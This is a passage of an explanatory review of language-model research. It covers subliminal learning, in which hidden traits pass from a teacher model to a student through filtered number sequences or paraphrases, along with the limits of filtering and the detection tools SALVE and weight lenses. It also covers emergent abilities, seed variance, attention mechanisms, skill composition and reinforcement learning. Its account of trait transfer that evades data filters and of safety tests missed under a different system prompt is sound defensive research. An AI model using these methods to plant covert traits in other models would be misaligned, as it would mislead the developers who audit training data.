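The researchers calculated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its internal representations with the cat prompt and with a neutral prompt. They then measured how fine-tuning had shifted the student's representations. This shift became closely aligned with the teacher's vector during training, whereas a control student trained on neutral numbers showed hardly any alignment. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Adding the student's shift to the original model made it favour cats, and undoing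 the shift in the trained student removed over half of its new preference.

On this account, the vector makes the teacher more inclined to mention cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the altered numbers. The student can predict those numbers better by learning the vector, and in doing so it also acquires the preference for cats.

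The signal in the text seems sparse. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites work by Simon Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Training on these tokens alone preserved the effect, and leaving them out weakened it.

Blank and colleagues' explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the better a steering vector worked on the original model, the more strongly the student acquired the preference (a correlation of 0.75). Steering and subliminal learning both failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs.

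The steering-vector explanation works less well for abilities. Dubiński and colleagues trained steering vectors directly on their tasks. On the random network, the best vector matched the student on ordinary inputs (0.39 against 0.38) but did much worse when they added 0.5 to every input (0.11 against 0.29). On letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8% but got no counts above 10 right, while the student got 11.1% of those right. They added each vector at only one layer and one token, so these results don't rule out a broader version of the explanation. Blank and colleagues themselves don't claim that steering vectors explain the whole effect.

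### Dependence on adapters, data and prompts

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of low-rank adapters. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. In their experiments, transfer was weak at the lowest ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and weakened again at higher ranks. They found no transfer with full fine-tuning.

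Feng and colleagues found that transfer had been weak at low ranks because every adapter used the same learning rate, and low-rank adapters need a higher one. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank separately, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. Full fine-tuning needed more data, as the student named cats only 3% of the time with 25,800 sequences but acquired the preference strongly with 500,000. Repeating a smaller dataset did not make up for its lack of variety, as students with high-rank adapters preferred cats less after 40 passes over 10,000 sequences than after two passes over 25,800 different ones.

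A suggested explanation is that a student with many adjustable weights and little data can memorise the number sequences one by one. A small adapter, a penalty on large changes or a wider range of examples makes memorising harder, so the student has to learn something general about the teacher. A liking for cats may be a simple change that helps to account for all the numbers.

Studies disagree about whether language models need an optimizer like Adam for subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues concluded that they do, but others had succeeded with plain gradient descent. The amount of data may also explain this disagreement, since Feng and colleagues got plain gradient descent to work with 100,000 different sequences but not with 10,000 repeated ones.

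The effect is not just an artefact of adapters, though it is sensitive to the details of training. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how large the effect can become, not what a typical developer should expect. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and none for the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans.

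Nief and colleagues' other main finding was that the trait appeared more often when the test used the same system prompt as training. A Qwen student trained with the model's default system prompt said "wolf" in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. Switching the adapter on only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the prompt restored most of the effect. Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing, so their results don't challenge this finding. A safety test with a different system prompt could miss a trait that users would see.

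### Related traits and images

A student may acquire a trait close to the teacher's instead of the same one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. A teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred.

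The teacher's trait came first among 30 candidates 25% of the time, compared with the 3% expected by chance. The gains were concentrated among similar traits, which fits the steering-vector explanation if similar traits have similar vectors. Adding a teacher's vector to the untrained model predicted the pattern of gains fairly well, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81.

The effect can also cross from text to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on number sequences using a Qwen model that also processes pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures shifted towards the teacher's favourite thing. The researchers then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a student whose teacher preferred cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage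 points more often. Students whose teachers preferred a colour or art style hardly changed the images.

Amjith and colleagues also trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that expressed hatred of cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that expressed love of cats and 8% for the original model. For cats, then, the numbers passed on mostly the topic and not the feeling about it. But students of a teacher that expressed hatred of crimson rarely named it as their favourite colour.

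### Transfer between different base models

Most tests between different base models have found little or no transfer. When Dubiński and colleagues trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between base models. Blank and colleagues' explanation is that a steering vector's side effects on numbers differ between models, so learning its own cat vector doesn't help a student predict another model's numbers.

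Two related methods pass traits between different models more easily. In one, called "phantom transfer", a teacher model with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove any answer that seems to reveal the preference. Follow-up work that Feng and colleagues cite found that the remaining answers still contain faint hints, which people and language models can often spot. Another model can learn from these hints because they carry meaning.

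The other method, logit-linear selection, doesn't generate any text. It takes an existing set of better and worse responses and scores each pair:

score = (log-probability gap with the trait prompt) − (log-probability gap without it)

The gap is the log-probability of the better response minus that of the worse one. Training a student model on the highest-scoring pairs can give it the trait, and Hu and colleagues report that this works across different student models.

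The conflicting results therefore probably involve two kinds of signal, one specific to a model and one that any model can learn. The first kind poses less risk to a laboratory that trains on a competitor's outputs than to one that repeatedly distils its own models into copies of the same base.

### What filtering can remove

Filters can remove explicit references to a trait, and better filters can remove some hints, but they can't reliably remove a pattern that has no meaning outside one model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's paraphrases of existing text, after strictly filtering out unfaithful ones. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 19 percentage points with unrelated text, and by 18 with text that contradicted the preference. Gisler, He and Qiu suggest recording which model produced the data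 and testing that model directly.

Keeping the student close to its starting weights does not reliably prevent the transfer either. Kitkana and Arora penalised weight changes in the digit network, most heavily early in training, but accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. In Feng and colleagues' language models, penalising weight changes strengthened the transfer.

Hu and colleagues developed a test, SALVE, that looks for the trait in the data. On average, no system prompt predicts a prompted teacher's replies better than the one that produced them, so SALVE searches for the prompt that best predicts the data. It first adjusts a set of 128 vectors, used in place of a system prompt, until the model predicts the data as well as possible. It then asks the model to write out this "prompt" in words, and builds up the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. In 18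 of 20 runs on number sequences, the recovered prompt named the right animal. The test also worked on some datasets that had not changed the student's preferences, so it can expose a trait that would appear only under different training settings.

SALVE is less suited to abilities. Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that matched their students at letter counting or predicting the random network, so SALVE may have no revealing prompt to recover. Amjith and colleagues instead examine the trained student with a "weight lens", which converts the changes in its weights into the words those changes make more likely. It identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that never appeared in generated images. The method needs the original weights for comparison, and they tested it on traits that a single word can name.

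## Why some abilities appear suddenly

A model can pass on only the abilities it has, and it sometimes acquires them abruptly. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is one of many that Wei and colleagues catalogued in 2022. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 68 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion did. The benefit of a prompting technique also depended on size, since having a model write out its steps before answering worked better than asking for the answer directly only at around 100 billion weights.

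### Jumps created by the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

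| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

As a model's loss falls, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. The longer the answer, the sharper the rise. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in a real answer aren't independent, but the formula, which assumes they are, produces curves much like the published jumps.

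Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with the 0.1% success rate in the first row has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so the test would probably fail to detect its slight ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, performance improved smoothly with size. Using more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

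Multiple-choice questions require only one correct answer, but their scoring is also all or nothing. If the probability a model assigns to the correct option rises from 49% to 51% on a two-option question, its score goes from 0 to 1. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under multiple-choice grading or exact matching. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that used those two rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also made simple image networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a score with a cut-off.

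Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved with size even among small models whose accuracy had not improved. The researchers considered the scoring rule an incomplete explanation because it did not show why accuracy rose sharply at one size and not another.

A jump caused by the scoring rule can still matter in practice. A program with one wrong token may not run, so someone who wants working code cares about the share of fully correct answers. But developers could have had more warning of such a jump, because a more sensitive test would have shown the smaller models improving.

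### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists think this work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Berti and colleagues point to tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where they still see jumps after the scoring rule is changed. They also object to the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total improvement by a typical step between neighbouring models. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump.

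The most extensive evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), whose *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares models by pre-training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Models with the same loss scored nearly the same, whatever their size.

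On eight tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), models performed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores started to rise.

Du and colleagues tested whether MMLU's all-or-nothing scoring was responsible for the sudden jump by measuring the probability the model gave to the correct option. This also stayed at chance until the loss fell to 2.2. A third measure, the Brier score, improved earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. But a model can lower its Brier score without learning any answers. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5,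 while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Du and colleagues' models did not get below 0.75 until their loss fell past 2.2. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some of LaMDA's jumps disappear when performance is measured with the Brier score, but part of that smooth improvement may have been the models becoming less overconfident.

Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an emergent ability by a loss threshold η:

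performance = f(L) if L < η, and chance level otherwise

L is the pre-training loss, and f rises as L falls. If the amount of training data is fixed, loss depends on the number of weights N roughly as L = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L_∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove and N₀ and α are constants. The ability then appears once the model reaches this size:

N = N₀ × (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

Because α is small, tasks with slightly different thresholds need models of very different sizes. If α is 0.083, a task whose threshold is 10% closer to L_∞ needs a model about 3.6 times as large. The account also explains why the size at which an ability appears varies between model families. For example, Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion weights beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more tokens and better-filtered text.

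A loss threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to another laboratory's model if that model trained on different text or split words into different tokens, because the losses aren't comparable. Scores also climb gradually after the threshold, so Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve more than a leap. And knowing the threshold doesn't explain what changed inside the model.

### The same model with a different seed

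In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models of each size, whereas most studies of scale train one. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote the answer backwards and used markers that showed which digits lined up. The researchers repeated the same training with 200 different random seeds for each model size.

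At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, and larger models were more likely to be in the successful group. This can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 30%, 45%, 60% and 75%. If someone trains one model of each size, the most likely results are failure, failure, success and success. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the most common score also jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually. On a similar counting task with 250 seeds, the researchers could produce either an abrupt curve or a nearly straight one by choosing which seed to plot.

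The models did need to be a minimum size. Successful runs first appeared abruptly when the addition models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded. On the counting task, no one-layer model could handle sequences longer than those in training, however wide the researchers made it.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, which changes smoothly as the model changes. This means that strict scoring did not produce the groups.

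To study language models without training each one from scratch, the researchers took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued training it on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix:

- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero on the MMLU test.
- With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing.
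- With more than 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or above.

Those models scored zero, which is worse than guessing, because they did not give valid answers. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether a model had learned the multiple-choice format, not in how much it knew. A version with 1.5 billion weights consistently learned the format with 10% MMLU questions.

Another experiment tested whether models learned the correct rule for forming English questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's "does" to the front. A model could also learn to move the first auxiliary, which produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in the training data fitted both rules. When 90% of the other sentences favoured the correct rule, models with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%.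 Adding layers made the models more consistent, but not always correct. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but a few scored 0% because they always applied the wrong rule.

Some results vary less between runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 training runs of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, using ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average scores on standard tests were similar across seeds, except for two runs of the largest model in which loss spiked during training. However, models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs can therefore have almost the same average score but differ in which questions they can answer.

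### What changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Pythia models of the same five sizes, also with ten seeds each. They tested each ability with a single prompt that has one correct next token. For example, one prompt lists the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, so the correct next token is 9. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

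All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to complete the repeated sequence, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a good deal between seeds. In each run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose steeply between one checkpoint and the next. Later checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the rise took less than 1% of the training run.

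Probability is a smooth measure, so exact-match scoring can't explain the rise. A steady change in the model's logits could still produce a fairly quick rise in probability, so the changes inside the model are more informative than the probability curve. As the probability rose, several attention heads changed what they attended to. In the digit task, one head went from spreading its attention roughly evenly to focusing on the previous token, and another began to attend to the token the model needed to copy.

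A similar pair of heads gives language models one of their best-understood abilities, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "tion" followed "atten" earlier and the model has just read "atten" again, it should predict "tion". One head first adds to each token a record of the token before it. In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, searches for a token whose record contains "atten", finds "tion", and raises its probability. This works even for sequences the model never saw in training. The ability probably develops suddenly because neither head is much use for this purpose without the other.

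Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form after roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training. Van der Wal and colleagues note that their models start giving better than random answers at about the same point, regardless of size or seed. Some basic mechanisms therefore seem to form at a fairly fixed point in training, even though other abilities vary between runs.

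To test whether the new attention patterns caused the ability, Baherwani and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying internal values from one model run into another. They took the first checkpoint that had the ability and the one just before it:

1. They gave both checkpoints the same prompt and recorded where each head in the later one directed its attention.
2. They made one head at a time in the earlier checkpoint use the later checkpoint's attention pattern. Its other weights stayed as they were.
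3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token, and picked the 16 heads with the largest effect.
4. They patched those heads together.

With these patches, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. It could already use the right tokens but was not attending to them. Patching fewer heads had a weaker effect, so the ability did not depend on a single head.

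The same approach worked for three more tasks: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and working out who receives something in a sentence about two people. In the last task, one head switched most of its attention from "John" to the correct answer, "Mary".

The researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they then tested, which makes a strong result more likely. When they repeated the digit-style copying test with different prompts on the largest model, the prompts shared 23% of their important heads on average, compared with 5% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 7% to 46% across seeds. Different examples of one ability also appeared at different times. A model may therefore learn an ability case by case, even if it learns each case suddenly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) likewise describes models that gradually built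 internal features before suddenly mastering a whole task.

### Why some attention patterns take so long to learn

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In the first, the model reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model has to learn which three input bits determine each output bit.

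The total loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply each time the model learned one output bit. In the case the researchers examined closely, two attention heads had focused on the relevant inputs just before the drop. Models trained with different random seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

The researchers then varied how many of the input bits affected the output. With 8 input bits, the model could learn any pattern. With 16, it struggled most when about half of them mattered, and with 32, it almost always failed to learn the pattern within 10,000 steps unless the output depended on just one bit or on all of them. The number of possible patterns may be part of the reason. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

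The second task used rows of coloured cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, according to one of 256 rules that the model has to infer from earlier rows. The correct attention pattern is simple, but the relevant cells are harder to find in longer rows. The initial period without progress grew with row length, and with 512 cells per row, no model improved within 10,000 steps. Changing the number of rules or colours usually did not affect the length of this period.

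In both tasks, the delay disappeared when Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. On the cell task, models then started improving after about 100 steps, regardless of row length. The delay had come from learning to find the right tokens, and the calculation that followed was comparatively easy.

These experiments also suggest why larger models acquire abilities earlier. Models with more attention heads learned both tasks better. The researchers suspect that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so adding heads is like making more attempts at a problem. Adding layers helped on the cell task with many rules, but models with 8 or 12 layers failed the bit task, which a single layer could solve.

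Earlier training can also change when an ability appears. In a small trial with four seeds, models that first trained on artificial sequences learned to complete repeated words sooner once they moved on to ordinary text. They did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists sooner.

Baherwani and colleagues note that all their language models had under a billion weights and that the abilities they studied were simple. Their artificial tasks also used patterns based on fixed positions, whereas an induction head must attend to a different position each time.

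### How sudden gains add up to a smooth loss curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* for why models' overall loss falls so smoothly even if they learn many things suddenly. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that it has either learned a given skill or not. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful first.

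Rank the skills from the most to the least frequently used, and suppose that the share of predictions needing skill number k follows a power law:

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Let the loss on those predictions be b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills still has the higher loss on everything that needs a later one, so its average loss is:

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

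For large n, the sum in brackets is roughly proportional to n^−α, so the gap between the model's loss and its lowest possible loss a shrinks as a power law. Researchers observe the same pattern when they scale up real models. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, the exponent α also describes how the loss falls with model size. With α = 0.083, learning twice as many skills closes only about 6% of the remaining gap, so a single new skill barely changes the average loss.

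Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset in which these assumptions hold by design. It contained 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly, following a power law.

Evidence from language models is less clear. The researchers measured how well seven Pythia models of different sizes predicted about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped sharply at one model size on a few tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. They interpret the more gradual improvement as a sign that predicting most tokens takes more than one skill, but it is also consistent with ordinary gradual learning. They say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, since there was only one run per size.

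They then tried to identify the skills in the smallest model. For each of 10,000 tokens, they calculated which changes to the weights would help the model predict it, and grouped tokens for which these changes were similar. One group involved continuing numerical sequences. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, but Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

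The theory is less accurate about training time. It predicts that loss falls more slowly with the number of training steps than with model size, with an exponent of α/(α + 1) instead of α. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. A rival "Domino" model, in which models learn skills one after another, predicts equal exponents for steps and size and seems to fit published results better. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), researchers disagree about whether frequency alone determines the order in which models learn skills.

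Other studies have looked directly for hidden jumps. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a training run of the language model BERT in which the overall loss fell gradually while the model's ability to use different lengths of context improved in a series of sudden steps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training.

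*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents a method for finding such jumps without knowing in advance which skill to look for. The method splits each change in a token's loss among the directions in which the weights moved. A direction's share is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved along it, with a correction for curvature. The method then groups tokens whose loss dropped at the same time along the same direction. This helps when predicting a token requires two skills, because the split may show two separate drops that blur together in the token's total loss.

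Researchers tested a new method for grouping tokens on a transformer with 9 million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens but did not isolate sums that involved carrying a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. With the new method, carrying made up 97% of the best group, though the method also produces many more groups and so has more chances to produce a pure one. About 36% of its groups showed a sudden improvement after the average loss had levelled off. In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, some groups matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and nobody has yet applied it to a large model.

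### What each explanation predicts

These explanations mostly concern different parts of the process, so several can be true at once. They do make different predictions:

| Source of the jump | What should happen if it is right | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | The jump disappears with partial credit or a larger test | 175 billion weights |
| Loss threshold | Models trained on the same data gain the ability at the same loss, whatever their size | 32 billion |
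| Chance differences between seeds | Repeating a run gives some successes and some failures, and scale changes the odds | 1.5 billion, partly retrained |
| Attention patterns | The ability arrives when certain heads change, and patching them brings it out earlier | 410 million |
| Many separate skills | Each skill appears suddenly, and frequently used skills appear first | 6.4 billion for token losses, 19 million for finding skills |

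The findings on loss thresholds conflict most clearly with the findings on seeds. The overall training losses of Zhao and colleagues' 80 Qwen runs formed a single cluster, but their MMLU results formed two. If loss determined ability, runs with nearly equal losses would have had similar results. Du and colleagues could not have seen this split because they did not repeat their runs with different seeds. Their thresholds may still describe the typical model well. Zhao and colleagues found the widest variation at model sizes where a task was just becoming learnable, and the larger Qwen model's results were consistent on the same data that had split the smaller model's results.

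Nobody has repeated the training of a model with hundreds of billions of weights often enough to see whether its abilities split in the same way between training runs. If they do, a developer that retrains one from scratch with the same data and settings can't assume that the new version lacks a dangerous ability just because the old one did.

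## How simple skills combine into new ones

Most useful tasks require several abilities. To answer a question about a company's accounts, a model has to find the right table, read the figures and do the arithmetic. Each of these is a component skill, a simple ability used as one step in a more complex task. A model that can combine such skills freely can do things that nobody trained it to do or thought to test.

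### Why nobody can list the combinations

Suppose a model has 1,000 skills. Nobody knows the real number, or even how best to count skills, but the size of the result hardly depends on it. The number of different sets of four is:

C(1000, 4) = (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / 24 ≈ 41 billion

The larger Olmo 3 model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 130 tokens for each set of four skills. A passage that uses ten skills covers 210 such sets at once, so a large training set might include many of them, though some skills rarely appear together. It can't include most sets of eight, because there are about 24 quintillion of them, more than four million for every one of Olmo 3's training tokens. If a model can handle most of these sets, it must be combining skills that never appeared together in its training data, and developers can't test all of those combinations.

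In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed a theory of why larger models get better at combining skills. They assume that each passage of text draws on a random handful of skills, and that a lower loss means the model misunderstands fewer passages. The passages that need a particular combination are then close to a random sample of all passages, so a model that misunderstands fewer passages overall should also do better on those that need almost any given combination. The model would then get better at combinations as it gets better at single skills, without separate training on each combination.

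If combining skills adds no difficulty of its own, a model that fails at each skill 2% of the time will fail at a set of four at most 8% of the time. If the failure rate for each skill falls to 1%, the same 8% limit applies to sets of eight. There are over 500 million times as many sets of eight as sets of four. But the assumption doesn't always hold, because models sometimes master every part of a task and still can't put the parts together.

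### The order in which skills appear

If complex abilities are built from simpler ones, the simpler ones should appear first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks made by chaining simple ones. One composite task is to put a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING".

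The researchers gave these tasks to checkpoints from ten models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart and covered up to the first trillion tokens of pre-training. A task counted as learned once the model got more than 80% of its questions right.

The models learned the tasks in much the same order. They first learned to copy text and work out simple references, then to switch between capital and small letters, then to handle word endings, and then to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Two models from the same developer agreed at 0.87, although one had trained mainly on ordinary language and the other on a mix oriented towards code.

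This agreement depends on using a fixed pass mark. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a set share of its own best score, the orders matched much less closely. A weak model can reach that share early on and still be bad at the task, because its best score is low.

The composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. The 54 include ties, which counted in the hypothesis's favour, and there could be many because the checkpoints were so far apart.

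Liu and colleagues also tried to predict when a model would learn a composite task. They recorded the model's average internal state while it answered each task correctly. They then hid one composite task's scores and estimated its learning curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar internal states. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. Predictions based only on simple tasks had larger errors for every model, so the curves of composite tasks have something in common that can't be predicted from simple tasks alone.

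The method can't give early warning of a new ability, because it needs a model that already does the task correctly. The researchers also had to leave out tasks whose scores barely changed during training, mostly ones that involved reversing a word. The stable order is likely to be more useful in practice, because if earlier models learned a worrying ability soon after a certain simple one, developers can watch for the simple one in the next model.

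### Evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies existing solutions

Pre-training gives a base model its initial skills. Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning then adds. Because it reinforces only the model's own answers, it might only make existing solutions more likely. In that case, the base model should, with enough attempts, solve every problem that its trained version can.

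Yang Yue and colleagues made this argument in 2025, in the study comparing distillation with reinforcement learning. They found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the base models often caught up with or overtook them when both had many attempts.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern with a Qwen3 base model of 4 billion weights. They trained a copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then tested both on 120 AIME problems. They also tested a hybrid of the two:

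| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model kept its lead over the base model past 64 attempts but lost it by 256. However, some of the base model's late successes may be lucky guesses.

The hybrid helps show what the training changed. At each step, both models compute their most likely next token from the text so far. If the two tokens differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's token, and otherwise it samples from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but in the main run the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the trained model's first-attempt gain.

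Most of the replaced tokens were ordinary words. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait", another word the trained model often uses, at fixed points cut the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model had learned when to stop and check, which a fixed rule can't reproduce.

The hybrid also solved more problems in 256 attempts (pass@256) than the trained model. Reinforcement learning had made the model's answers less varied, so the trained model's pass@256 understates the value of what it learned. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the hybrid found solutions the base model could never reach, and the hybrid's lead over the base model was within the margin of error.

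In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 school mathematics problems that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they gave the base model 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. These were easy problems that the base model had failed only once, so the result is weak evidence about problems far beyond a model's ability.

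The same researchers found that a short period of reinforcement learning mostly taught a related model to put its answers in the required format. The share of answers that were both correct and in that format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. A much longer run raised the share correct in any format to 40.8%, so the training did eventually improve the model's mathematics as well.

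### Evidence that it builds new combinations

The opposing side relies mainly on experiments in which researchers control exactly what a model has learned. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes one that Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran in 2025. They first trained models on single functions such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to apply one function to the result of the other, an ability they could use in new settings.

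Park, Kaur and Arora argue in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) that chaining functions is only one way to combine skills. They used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 3, 2 and 2 can reach 16 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, but removed every puzzle built on the form A/B + C, including longer versions such as A/(B + C) + D.

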